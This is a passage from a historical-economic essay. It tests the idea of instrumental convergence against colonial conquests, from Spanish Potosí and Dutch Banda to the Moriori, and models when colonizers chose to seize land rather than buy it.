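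Because the conquerors were in debt, they wanted something they could ship, weigh and divide. A merchant who had sold crossbows on credit could not take Mexican land as payment. They had gone into debt to join expeditions, which Kicza says men did to get quick wealth, land and laborers. Those who already had these things, or had set themselves up as artisans or merchants, typically did not want to go on another expedition. The recruits were men who had missed out when a colony's founders divided the spoils, along with new arrivals from Spain. Kicza thinks "adventurer" is a very poor word for the conquerors, because they were ruthless while they had nothing but "satisfied and sedentary" once they were comfortable.

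That is good evidence against greed, because it shows people stopping. But a comfortable conqueror continued to live on the tribute and forced labor of the people in his encomienda. Conquerors also accepted substitutes. Columbus was looking for spices as well as gold, and the men who followed him settled for land and laborers.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Gómara writes that in the flight from Tenochtitlán in 1520, the men who had loaded themselves with gold and jewels died in the greatest numbers. He says that the gold killed them and that they died rich. This looks like a severe failure to weigh the danger of keeping the gold, though frightened men who owed money may simply have misjudged how fast they could run with it. The Franciscan friar Motolinía, who worked in Mexico for decades, blamed the country's miseries on men who would ruin their souls for a few bars of gold in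 a chest, but he doesn't say how long they kept the gold there.

So gold was mostly a means to other ends. The instrumental reading fits Columbus, and it fits the ordinary members of the expeditions even better. Some men were surely also greedy in the strict sense, but we can explain what we know of the group without assuming that greed.

### Honor

Expedition members wanted gold largely for the rank it could buy. Most came from the broad middle of Spanish society, while the high nobility stayed at home. Kicza cites a list of the 93 men present at the founding of Panama in 1519, which identifies only three as gentry. Las Casas sneered at such men for rising above their birth, but he was right that they wanted to.

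Becoming a marquis raised Cortés above every other conqueror in Mexico because the king had not made them all marquises. An encomienda also raised its holder above the settlers who had none, but its tribute fed his household whatever his neighbors had. Each province held only so many Indigenous communities, so granting one to a rival left fewer for everyone else.

Díaz's grievances are therefore full of comparisons. He complains that Cortés kept the best grants for himself and gave others to relatives and friends newly arrived from Spain. He imagines Fame asking where the veterans' palaces and coats of arms are, since many noble families display arms for deeds no greater than theirs. Columbus also resented rivals. He wrote that the whole court had called his plan a delusion for seven years, and that now everyone "down to the very tailors" wanted permission to make discoveries, which he thought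 injured his honor. More explorers would have gained Spain more land but made Columbus less exceptional.

Honor had practical uses too. Díaz lists captains who went to court in person and came away with governorships, and in old age he had grown children to support. Yet he also wanted the names of his dead comrades written in letters of gold, though they could no longer benefit from a reputation. He also says that when royal judges sold off Cortés's property to meet claims over the missing treasure, he and other friends of Cortés signed a paper refusing any share of it. Their stated reason was that the gold had gone to the emperor as proof of their loyalty, which is hard to reconcile with a love of money. The story may be flattering, but it shows that Díaz thought refusing the money would make him look good.

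The desire for rank also explains why some men kept going after they had become rich. Hernando de Soto came home to Spain from Peru with a fortune. After the king made him governor of Cuba, he spent it on an expedition to Florida, and he died on the Mississippi in 1542. He seems to have wanted a conquest to match those of Cortés and Pizarro, since a man who only wanted to own gold would have stayed in Spain with it.

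The explanation based on human appetites is strongest for honor. Honor was useful, but people wanted far more of it than they could use, and no fixed amount was enough because they compared themselves with other Spaniards. They wanted status rather than gold, so "greed" is not quite the right word. Their desire for status still made the demand for gold and labor much larger than a comfortable life would have required.

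### Conversion

The Spanish crown turned saving souls, a goal that has nothing to do with resources, into a demand for submission. In 1513 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted the Requerimiento, or "requirement", a statement that Spanish commanders were to read to Indigenous people before making war on them. They often read it in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. Palacios Rubios argued that authority had passed from God to Saint Peter, then to the popes, and then by papal grant to the rulers of Castile. The listeners therefore had to accept the Church and the Spanish monarchs as their superiors and let priests preach to them, though the crown promised not to force anyone to convert. If they refused or delayed, the Spaniards threatened to attack and enslave them and take their goods, and held them responsible for any deaths that followed.

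So people could keep their religion, at least on paper, but not their independence. This makes sense for someone who sincerely wants converts, because a local ruler can expel missionaries and a governor can protect them. Political control helps a religious project, as it helps most others. Even Las Casas described the Indies as lands that God and the Church had entrusted to the Castilian crown to rule and to convert.

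But he saw no need for conquest and thought the violence was defeating its supposed purpose. He tells of an Indigenous lord who asked a priest whether Christians went to heaven. The priest said that the good ones did, and the lord replied that he would rather go to hell than be among such cruel people.

Most expeditions seem to have given conversion a low priority. Kicza finds that even the major mainland campaigns took few clergy, who went to minister to the Spaniards, and that serious missionary work followed the conquest. He concludes that zeal to convert did not drive Spain's expansion across the Atlantic. Baptized people still owed tribute, so Spaniards could collect it whether or not people converted. Smith thought that the pious purpose "sanctified the injustice of the project", meaning that it made the search for gold respectable.

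That judgment fits the Requerimiento better than it fits some conquerors, such as Cortés. A friar on his expedition repeatedly had to stop him from arguing with native priests or desecrating their shrines, because the friar feared angering local lords. If religion had been only an excuse for Cortés, he would have had no reason to risk useful alliances for it.

Conversion was a final goal for the missionaries, and to some degree for Columbus and Cortés. For most of the men on the expeditions it was closer to a license, useful for getting other things. Greed explains neither attitude. Those who sincerely wanted converts had a reason to want control of a country even if it had no gold.

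## Whether colonizers with different aims took the same things

A missionary and a fortune-hunter could both want control of the same valley. If that was typical, colonizers with quite different aims should have taken much the same things. Historians can check what colonizers took more easily than why they took it, because land deeds, labor rolls and cargo lists often survive where candid diaries do not.

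| Group | Stated aim | What it took | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish crown at Potosí | Revenue, defense of the faith | Silver, labor | Forced-labor draft |
| Dutch East India Company in Banda | Profit | Nutmeg groves, labor | Treaty, then invasion and slavery |
| New England Puritans | A godly commonwealth | Farmland, some captives | Purchase, settlement, war |
| William Penn's sons in Pennsylvania | Paying family debts | Land | Fraud |
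| Jesuits in the Americas | Saving souls | Land, labor | Grants, purchase, slavery |
| Black American settlers in Liberia | Freedom | Land, later labor | Purchase under threat, war, coercion |
| Māori invaders of the Chatham Islands | A safe home | Land, labor | Killing and enslavement |

### Seven groups

Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire. Free laborers worked the mines in the 1550s, but then epidemics killed so many people that wages rose. The crown wanted to restore production. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) recounts that the viceroy Francisco Toledo ordered an inventory of the mines in 1571 to find the minimum number of conscripts this would require. From 1573 the labor draft, called the mita, required more than 200 Indigenous communities to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines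 at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. A community that could not find enough men had to pay enough silver to hire wage workers in their place.

The crown therefore accepted a substitute for the labor, as one would expect if it wanted the labor only for the silver. Philip II, in turn, spent the silver on wars across Europe and still defaulted on his debts several times.

The Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, grew most of the world's nutmeg. The Dutch East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders, first used contracts to obtain it. In a 1616 treaty, which *Treaties, Trade and Violence* reproduces, Bandanese leaders promised to sell their spices only to the Dutch, and not to the English, French, Javanese, Malays or anyone else. The Company treated breaches of such treaties as grounds for violence, and in 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded.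 His forces executed 44 chiefs and deported about 800 people, according to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, but more died of hunger and hardship after fleeing to the mountains. The Company then divided the nutmeg gardens among settlers, who worked them with enslaved people.

Nobody knows how many Bandanese died. A common estimate of the population before the conquest is about 15,000. Winn (2010), in *Slavery and cultural creativity in the Banda Islands*, cites a later count by a German in the Company's service, who found 560 native Bandanese on the islands, half of them enslaved, and 1,919 slaves from elsewhere.

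The conquest probably didn't make the nutmeg groves more productive. *Colonisation and Cultivation* (2026) argues that growing methods stayed much the same and that productivity stagnated or fell. But the Company could still profit from the conquest without growing more nutmeg, because its monopoly kept other buyers out.

The Puritans who settled Massachusetts from 1630 wanted a society that lived by God's law. They mostly took farmland, some of which they bought. Their governor, John Winthrop, argued that land nobody had enclosed or improved was open to anyone who would use it. In the Pequot War of 1636–1638, English soldiers and their Indigenous allies burned a fortified village and killed hundreds of people, and the colonists enslaved many of the war's captives.

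Pennsylvania allows a comparison within one family. William Penn was a Quaker, a member of a Christian group that rejects war, and after receiving his charter in 1681 he set out to buy land from the Delawares who lived on it. One purchase stalled in 1686 because he failed to send enough trade goods, and the deed stayed unsigned. By the 1730s the family was deep in debt and settlers were arriving in large numbers. According to Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Walking Purchase*, Penn's sons John and Thomas and their agent, James Logan, presented the unsigned draft as a real sale of the land a man could walk in a day and a half. They showed the Delaware leaders a misleading map and had a path cleared in advance. In September 1737 three hired walkers set off fast, and one covered more than 60 miles. Surveyors then slanted the boundary to take in more land. The Encyclopedia puts the loss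 at perhaps more than a million acres, while History on Trial's *The Literature of Justification* puts it at 500,000 to 750,000.

Penn and his sons all wanted land and had money troubles, but they used very different methods to get it. Historians quoted by ExplorePAHistory point to the sons' rejection of their father's Quakerism and to a mixture of debt and greed. Belief seems to have affected what the Penns would do to get land much more than whether they wanted it. But the colony also grew much stronger between 1686 and 1737, so belief may not account for all of the difference.

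The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, are the best European case for convergence. In the region of Paraguay they gathered Guaraní people into missions and kept out slave raiders and Spaniards who wanted their labor. But to fund its colleges, the order also acquired sugar estates, vineyards and ranches. By the time the Spanish king expelled the Jesuits from his empire in 1767, they were among the largest slaveholders in the Americas. In 1838 the Jesuits of Maryland arranged to sell 272 enslaved people, partly to pay the debts of Georgetown College. Jesuits took a vow of poverty and could not keep an estate's profits, so personal greed explains little of why the order forced people to grow sugar.

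The settlers of Liberia had better reason than almost anyone to hate forced labor, since many had been born in slavery. The American Colonization Society, a largely white organization that wanted free Black Americans to move to Africa, sent its first ship in 1820. Its agents obtained the site of the capital for a small quantity of goods, reportedly after one of them pointed a pistol at a local ruler. After independence in 1847, the settlers and their descendants governed the country, fought Indigenous peoples for control of land and trade, and long denied them the vote, though the settlers had not emigrated to do these things. In 1930 a League of Nations inquiry found that senior officials had helped ship forced laborers to plantations on a Spanish island.

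Only one of the seven conquests was carried out by people with no European or American background. In late 1835, about 900 Māori of two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the Chatham Islands, some 500 miles east of New Zealand. Wars with other Māori had pushed them out of their homeland, and they had heard that the islands were rich in food and that the inhabitants did not fight. About 1,700 Moriori lived there, under an ancestral law against killing. Moriori leaders met and decided to keep the law and offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders attacked before the leaders could make the offer. They killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest, and within three decades only about 100 Moriori remained.

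The Māori who conquered the Moriori wanted somewhere secure to live, and they took land and labor, though they sought neither gold nor converts and had no king to satisfy. But the Moriori, who shared Polynesian ancestors with them, had given up war centuries earlier, so shared ancestry did not lead the two peoples to adopt the same policy on war.

These cases fit the convergence thesis, but they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. "Land and labor" covers almost everything a settler could use. Anyone who moves somewhere needs a place to live and something to eat, so settlers of every creed can be expected to want land. The evidence would be stronger if they had all seized it from the inhabitants by force, but the Puritans and the elder Penn bought at least some of theirs. It is weakened further because all seven groups are on the list for having taken something.

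### Strangers who took less

Between 1405 and 1433, Chinese fleets under the admiral Zheng He made seven voyages through Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean, some reaching East Africa. They carried more than 20,000 men and could have overpowered most of the ports they visited, yet they founded no colonies. This was partly because the Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him and send tribute. He rewarded them with gifts that could be worth more than the tribute.

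The emperor did use force, however. His fleet fought in Sumatra and carried off a ruler from Sri Lanka, and in 1407 his armies annexed neighboring Vietnam, which the Ming held for twenty years before a rebellion drove them out. He was evidently willing to take a country when he could march an army into it. Distance and expense were probably major reasons he didn't take countries farther away. His successors ended the voyages while officials complained of the cost and the Mongols threatened the northern frontier.

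Fur traders in Canada depended on Indigenous people who knew where the beaver were, trapped them and prepared the skins. For much of its first century, the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, kept mainly to posts on the shore and waited for furs to arrive. The traders wanted profit as much as any planter did, but a trapper they mistreated could disappear into the forest or sell to the French. In the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, Russian traders also depended on local skill, since they could not hunt sea otters nearly as well as the Aleuts, but they took hostages from the villages and forced the men to hunt. The traders' dependence did not protect the Aleuts, who lived on islands and at first had no rival buyer to turn to.

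The Portuguese began on the West African coast in the 1440s with slave raids. African forces beat back several of them, and the Portuguese soon switched to buying captives from local rulers and merchants. They shipped away growing numbers of people but did not seize the land. Disease also kept Europeans near their ships. The economist Simon Johnson reports in his *Nobel Lecture* (2025) that most slave traders spent as little time ashore as possible, and that soldiers stationed at Freetown in 1813–1817 died at a rate of 483 per 1,000. In Brazil, where resistance and disease were less of an obstacle, the Portuguese seized land on a vast scale.

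Even the Dutch East India Company, which destroyed Banda, usually had to trade. *The Perkeniersstelsel* (Hsu, 2021), a thesis on the Banda plantations, describes how the Dutch repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of Asian middlemen. They expelled Chinese traders from the clove islands in 1615, then ran short of supplies and paid more for cloves. They tried again on Taiwan between 1622 and 1625 to buy deerskins cheaply, but couldn't collect enough before the monsoon ended. Hsu concludes that the Dutch could win battles but struggled to find the people and food to run the places they conquered.

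Cost and capacity explain the restraint of the fur traders, the Portuguese and the Dutch better than their goals do. Goals seem to have mattered much only for the Ming, and even there they don't explain everything. That supports the view that many kinds of agent would take useful things if they could. It also means this sort of restraint can end abruptly. Once quinine, steamships and better guns made the African interior less deadly for Europeans, their governments divided nearly all of it within a few decades.

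### Taking whatever was in short supply

Colonizers took different things in different places, even when they came from the same country. Johnson points out that the British Empire bought and sold enslaved Africans, ruled India through a company and then a bureaucracy, and filled Australia and New Zealand with migrants. British culture can't explain the difference, since it was present in all of these places. A better explanation is that each place was short of something different.

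The economist Evsey Domar worked out the logic for forced labor in *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969, published in 1970), which begins with a puzzle from Russian history. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later, even though land became more plentiful over that time, which might be expected to benefit workers.

Suppose a family can settle on free land and grow 100 bushels of grain a year. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 100 bushels, so a landowner who hires workers has nothing left over. Now suppose the government forbids peasants to leave, and a family can survive on 50 bushels. The landowner can take the other 50. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can't all exist together, although any two can. The Russian state needed landowners to serve as soldiers, but peasants were fleeing to the vast new lands it had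 conquered, so it barred them from leaving.

Domar also explained why an owner may keep slaves even when free workers produce more. The owner gains from freeing them only if the extra output exceeds the extra cost:

P_free − P_slave > W_free − W_slave

Here P is what a worker produces, and W is the free worker's wage or the slave's subsistence. If a free worker grows 120 bushels and a slave grows 90, freeing the slave raises output by 30 bushels. But if the free worker's wage is 80 bushels and the slave's subsistence is 30, the owner must give the worker 50 more bushels to gain those 30, so he will refuse to free him. Ending slavery would raise the country's output but make the owner poorer.

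The mita fits this reasoning well. After the epidemics, workers were scarce and could demand high wages, and the crown responded with a labor draft. The colonial American North also fits. Domar cites it as a place with free land and free farmers but no large class of idle landlords.

Domar acknowledged that free land does not produce serfdom unless a government acts, and that his model does not predict when it will. The Black Death made land plentiful in Western Europe after 1348, but serfdom did not return to England. Several historians have argued that serfdom declined because peasants now had vacant farms to go to, according to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*. Scarcity gives lords more reason to coerce workers, but it also makes workers harder to hold. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* measured the net effect using data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. More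 land per worker meant more coercion, though the effect weakened as land became more abundant. Bohemian lords already had the legal power to coerce, so the result supports Domar's claim about their incentive but is much weaker evidence about where serfdom comes from.

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) applies a similar idea to colonies. It argues that where Europeans found many people and a working tax system, it was profitable to take over the taxes or force people into mines and plantations. Where few people lived, Europeans settled and set up secure property rights, at least for one another.

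In their earlier paper, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive and set up "extractive states" where disease made that unlikely. They divided 64 former colonies into four groups by the death rate of early Europeans. In 1900, people of European descent made up 32% of the population in the group with the lowest death rates and 0.5% in the group with the highest. Death rates also influenced religious settlers such as the Pilgrims, who decided against Guyana because so many Europeans died there. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

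Colonizers also differed in who got the profits, though they all took from the people they colonized. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in Africa the profits went to the state in the Portuguese colonies, to King Leopold personally in the Belgian Congo, and often to private firms in the British colonies.

The 2001 paper mainly aimed to show that colonial institutions still affect national income, which required good figures on settler deaths. Albouy, in *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*, objected that the paper assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries, and that it mixed figures for laborers, bishops and soldiers on campaign in a way that favored the theory. He found that the link between settler deaths and insecure property was no longer robust once he corrected these problems. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that he had dropped almost 60%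 of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had coded the campaigns inconsistently. The dispute continued after the Nobel announcement, when the statistics blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) relayed an economist's complaint that the data could be used to show just about anything. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) makes similar objections to the population and city data in the 2002 paper.

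Most of this dispute is about why some countries are rich today. The important claim for what colonizers took is the more modest one that they settled healthy, thinly populated places and taxed or conscripted people in crowded ones. Unreliable death rates would weaken the statistical evidence for that claim too, but not the evidence from the decisions of the Pilgrims and the convict committee.

Colonizers settled Massachusetts even though it had little gold, which is evidence against a craving for one particular thing, such as gold. It is weaker evidence against greed in general, because someone who always wants more wealth will take silver in Peru, nutmeg in Banda and farms in New England.

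### Two claims on the same workers

Dell's study of the mita measures its effects much more precisely than the comparisons between whole countries do. Villages on one side of a boundary sent a seventh of their men to the mines, while those on the other side sent none. If the two sides were otherwise alike, the mita would explain any sudden difference in living standards at the boundary today. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

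Much of the mita boundary ran along the steep edge of the Andes, so the land on its two sides differed in places. Dell therefore studied only a stretch in southern Peru where both sides were equally high. Tribute rates from 1572, just before the mita began, were about the same on both sides, which suggests that Spanish officials thought the districts equally prosperous. She estimates that the mita was taking about 3% of the adult men living within Peru's present borders at any given time. Many more served at some point, since men in the affected districts were supposed to go once every seven years.

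The mita labor draft ended in 1812. In 2001, household consumption in the former mita districts was still around 25% lower than just outside their boundary, and in 2005 stunted growth among young schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common. Dell controlled for location in three ways. In the most flexible, which used latitude and longitude, the effect on consumption was about as large but not statistically significant. The household survey was small for such a demanding test. The results on children's height, from a census of more than 100,000 pupils, also indicate that the former mita districts were worse off.

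In Dell's explanation, the crown wanted workers for silver and Spanish landowners wanted them for their estates, so the crown restricted large estates inside the mita area to protect its supply. Under convergence, one would expect parties with different aims to compete for workers if labor is useful for almost anything. Being outside the crown's reach also helped people more than the landowners had intended. Dell thinks that landowners outside the area later secured roads and protected their districts from the state, while peasants inside it lost land to confiscation after the mita ended.

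### Why seven cases do not count as seven

Colonizers with different aims might have taken similar things because they shared an upbringing, rather than for a reason that would move any capable agent. The Spanish, Dutch, English and Jesuit colonizers were all Christians from western Europe with similar ideas about property, and they sold in connected markets. The Liberian settlers had grown up in the United States and took American habits with them, including, for some, the plantation house. Their similar choices are therefore weaker evidence of instrumental convergence than the same choices by unrelated groups would be.

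Statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With six cases and a correlation of 0.8, that is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between the goals of Puritans and Jesuits, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but the six Western cases could easily be worth no more than two.

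A Jesuit college could use silver because merchants would accept it for books, food or building stone. Shared markets made silver useful for almost any purpose, as the convergence thesis requires, but only for groups that took part in the trade. No such market drove the conquest of the Chatham Islands, where the invaders took land and labor and had no interest in precious metal.

The Moriori case is therefore stronger evidence than any one of the others, though it isn't wholly independent either. The invaders arrived on a European ship they had commandeered, and they had been displaced by wars that European muskets had made far deadlier.

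Self-selection also complicates the comparison, because colonizers were not a random sample of the people of their time. People content with a small farm in Castile, a Quaker meeting in Bristol or a contemplative life in a monastery mostly stayed at home. The record therefore leaves out many of the goals that gave people no reason to cross an ocean. We can learn something from convergence among those who went about goals that need more resources, but not how common such goals are.

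### Rivalry as a third explanation

Some colonizers may have taken things mainly to keep others from taking them first. The economic historian Philip Hoffman developed the best-known version of this idea in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He describes European politics as a tournament in which rulers kept fighting for prizes such as territory, glory and victory over enemies of the faith. Constant fighting with guns and armed ships made Europeans better at using both, and private adventurers carried the weapons and skills abroad.

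In a simple version of the tournament, two equally matched kings compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses how much to spend, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If both spend 5, each has an even chance and expects to gain 45. But either king could then do better by raising his spending to about 17, so spending rises until each spends 25. Their chances are still even, but each now expects to gain only 25 and needs five times as much money, even though neither has become greedier.

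The need for money is a form of instrumental convergence, for the reason Hobbes gave: whatever a king wants, he needs soldiers if his neighbor has them, and soldiers cost silver. The prize in Hoffman's account is different, because his kings fought largely for glory and their subjects paid most of the cost. Rulers who cared nothing for glory would have had less to fight over. Through rivalry, some rulers' desire for status created a demand for resources among people who did not necessarily share that desire.

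Rivalry also explains some seizures better than others. It fits the Banda treaty, which listed forbidden buyers. In Africa, Acemoglu and colleagues judge that competition between the great powers played some part after the mid-nineteenth century but that economic motives mattered more. No other European power was near Mexico in 1519, but Cortés had a Spanish rival, the governor of Cuba, who had tried to cancel his expedition. A rich conquest to present to the king was Cortés's best protection against being hanged as a rebel.

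## When taking pays better than trading or leaving alone

Rivals and creditors gave colonizers reasons to want land and silver quickly, but people who want something quickly can still buy it or go without. Its usefulness alone doesn't determine whether they will fight for it.

### Buying, fighting and staying home

Suppose a resource is worth R to someone who wants it, and its holder will sell it for a price t. Buying leaves him with R − t. Fighting costs him c and succeeds with probability p, and if he loses he gets nothing. Let m be the weight he gives to harming the holders. Fighting is then worth pR − c − m to him on average, so seizure beats purchase when

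t > (1 − p)R + c + m

The left side is the price he avoids paying. The right side is the sum of the risk of losing the resource in a defeat, the cost of the war, and his moral reluctance.

Suppose a settler with no scruples (m = 0) could buy land worth 100 to him for 40. If he has an even chance of winning a fight for it and fighting costs 20, fighting is worth 30 and buying is worth 60, so he buys. If he is 95% sure of winning and fighting costs only 5, fighting is worth 90, so he fights, even though he wants the land no more than before.

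If the price is fixed, greed for the land doesn't make him more likely to fight. If he values the same land at 1,000, buying is worth 960 and fighting is worth 945 even with the better odds, so he buys. The more he wants the land, the less willing he is to risk losing a battle for it. This can change if the holder notices his eagerness and raises the price, or if his greed extends to money, because then he hates parting with the 40 and lost lives count for less beside the wealth at stake.

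If the holder won't sell at any price, the settler compares fighting with staying home, which has a payoff of zero, and he fights if pR > c + m. With an even chance of winning and a cost of 20, he would rather buy, but he will attack if the holder refuses to sell. Greed does favor seizure here. If fighting costs 60, a settler with an even chance of winning stays home when the land is worth 100 to him and attacks when it is worth 200.

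In the 1830s the US government pressed Indigenous nations east of the Mississippi to move west. Communities in Michigan refused, and only 651 of their roughly 8,000 people left. The Cherokee in Georgia refused too, but they had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on their land. A small group signed a removal treaty in 1835, which the Cherokee Nation rejected as invalid. In 1838 the army marched the rest west, and thousands died. The Michigan communities were probably protected more by their colder climate and poorer soil than by officials' scruples.

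The weight m can also be negative. A man who hates the holders, or wants the glory of beating them, might fight for land he could have had for less.

### Prices under threat

So far the price has been fixed, but a strong buyer can push it down. The settler who is 95% sure of winning has no reason to pay more than 10, since fighting would cost him 10 on average, including the risk of defeat. A holder who expects to lose may accept 10 or less. The settler then gets nearly everything he could have taken by force, but the transfer appears in the archive as a sale.

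*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested this idea on American Indian treaties and concluded that the US government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid. In 1851 the Dakota sold most of their land for $3,750,000, about 12 cents an acre, payable over decades. They received little of it, according to *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties* (Why Treaties Matter). The historian Michael Witgen calls such treaty-making involuntary or coercive. In *Indian Country and the Origins of the United States* (2023), he explains that federal officials made clear to Native leaders that a treaty was their only chance of being paid at all.

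*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models settlers who can combine violence with payment, rather than having to choose between raiding and trading. In the model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats and settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. The Indigenous group then decides how strongly to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a payment, and the group accepts it or goes to war. The settlers use violence before the offer so that they can pay less. Activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the payment.

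One reason people still fight when threats work so well is that the holders may value the land far more than the settlers do. Suppose the land is worth 400 to the holders and a war would cost them 5. A 5% chance of keeping the land is worth 20 to them, or 15 after the cost of the war, so they would want at least 15 to give it up. The settler offers at most 10, so the holders fight a war they will almost certainly lose. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo reach a similar result, in which war becomes more likely as the holders' attachment to the land rises relative to its money value to the settlers, and as the holders have less use for what the settlers pay with.

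### Who pays for the war

In the best-known economic study of this choice, *Raid or Trade*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why relations between Native Americans and settlers became more violent over time if both sides preferred a settlement. They answered that the relative difficulty of fighting and bargaining changed. The American Conservative gives examples of how this could happen: better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them, while clear land rights that other tribes recognize make bargaining easier.

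They compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. *Raid or Trade*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, says that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. A newspaper column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change a little later. It says that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. According to the column, battles soared and treaties ceased after the army expanded during the Civil War.

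Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this to the rise of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. With a permanent army, they could lobby the federal government to fight for them, and officers could advance their careers by fighting.

Suppose land worth 100 is for sale at 40, a war would cost 30, and the settlers have an 80% chance of winning. If they pay for the war themselves, fighting is worth 50 on average and buying is worth 60, so they buy. If distant taxpayers cover 27 of the 30, fighting is worth 77 to the settlers, so they fight, although their country as a whole would still do better to buy. Thomas Jefferson saw this problem in 1792, when he wrote that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

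The counts fit the idea that people fight more when fighting is less of a burden to them, but they are weaker evidence about the army's role. The United States already had regular troops before the 1840s and used them to remove the Cherokee. The army also shrank by about half in the decade after 1867, when some of the most famous wars on the Plains took place, though it stayed larger than before the Civil War. Meanwhile, the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railroads brought settlers and soldiers west. Either change could have made war more tempting without any new army.

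The treaty count has problems too. It treats the Cherokee removal treaty of 1835 as a peaceful settlement. Treaties stopped in 1871 because Congress banned new ones, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate could approve.

*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) examines Acadia, now part of Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, where French colonists lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with almost no violence. The French crown largely ignored the colony. It collected no taxes there and gave little military help, so colonists who started a war would have had to fight and pay for it largely by themselves. Both peoples also made decisions by near-unanimous consent, which made it hard for a few land-hungry families to draw everyone else into a war. In Quebec, by contrast, France sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend a colony of 3,215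 people, and those soldiers campaigned against the Mohawk.

The fur trade helped, but Candela and Geloso argue that it can't explain the peace alone, because regions with far larger fur trades had wars. Another explanation is that the Acadians made much of their farmland by building dykes and draining salt marshes. The Mi'kmaq preferred to hunt in the wooded uplands, so the Acadians were farming land that their neighbors valued less. Candela and Geloso treat the dykes as a commitment to peace, because war would have put an expensive investment at risk. But farming the marshes may also have kept the peace by giving the two peoples less to fight about.

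The peace ended when New Englanders and other British settlers, who wanted the Acadians' farms, could call on an army. In 1755 British forces began deporting the Acadians, at least 7,000 people in all. The British government had disapproved of the plan but paid for it anyway.

### New Zealand and Australia

Britain colonized both Australia and New Zealand but treated their inhabitants differently. Claire Zabel compares the two cases in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an informal post based on light reading and conversations with AI systems. The British treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody. In New Zealand they signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840, and although the English and Māori texts differed badly on sovereignty, it preserved some Māori land rights. Zabel attributes the difference partly to Māori guns and forts, leaders the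 British could negotiate with, the value of Māori as trading partners, and a humanitarian movement in Britain that had grown stronger in the fifty years between the two settlements.

Historians support much of this, especially the military part. James Belich argues in his history of the New Zealand Wars that Māori designed earthworks that removed much of British artillery's advantage. At Gate Pā in 1864, some 230 defenders repelled an assault by a British force of about 1,700. But Aboriginal Australians fought too. Henry Reynolds has documented armed resistance across the Australian frontier, usually by small groups that could make settlement dangerous but not stop it.

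According to the legal historian Stuart Banner, the naturalist Joseph Banks told British officials before they settled Australia that few people lived there and that the inhabitants did not farm. The officials therefore expected to find nobody who owned the land and could sell it, a point Zabel's account leaves out. In terms of the model, they didn't compare t with anything, because they never looked for a price.

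The humanitarian movement seems to have mattered less than the Maori's ability to make war expensive. The movement was already influential in 1836, when the document founding the colony of South Australia recognized Aboriginal people's rights to the land they occupied, but the colonists largely ignored that provision. A year earlier, the governor of New South Wales had voided a private attempt to buy Aboriginal land near what is now Melbourne, declaring that the land belonged to the Crown. Aboriginal people got no treaty from the empire that signed one with the Maori in the same few years.

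The treaty didn't protect Māori for long after the balance changed. Settlers outnumbered them by about 1860. In 1863 the colonial government invaded the Waikato region, and it later confiscated some 3 million acres in several parts of the North Island. Māori lost much more land through sales, many of them after a new court had turned communal land into individual shares that could be bought one at a time.

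### Abolition and the end of empire

If m were always close to zero, nobody would give up a profitable form of taking. Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best-known case of a country apparently doing so. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and the navy spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) examines the case because states almost never sacrifice significant income, lives or security for moral goals. By a common estimate, the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year, including higher sugar prices and lost business as well as ships.

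Some historians think Britain gave up less than this suggests. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian sugar colonies were in decline and that industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted. Self-interest could also explain the naval patrols, since British planters who could no longer import enslaved people had good reason to want Cuban and Brazilian planters cut off too.

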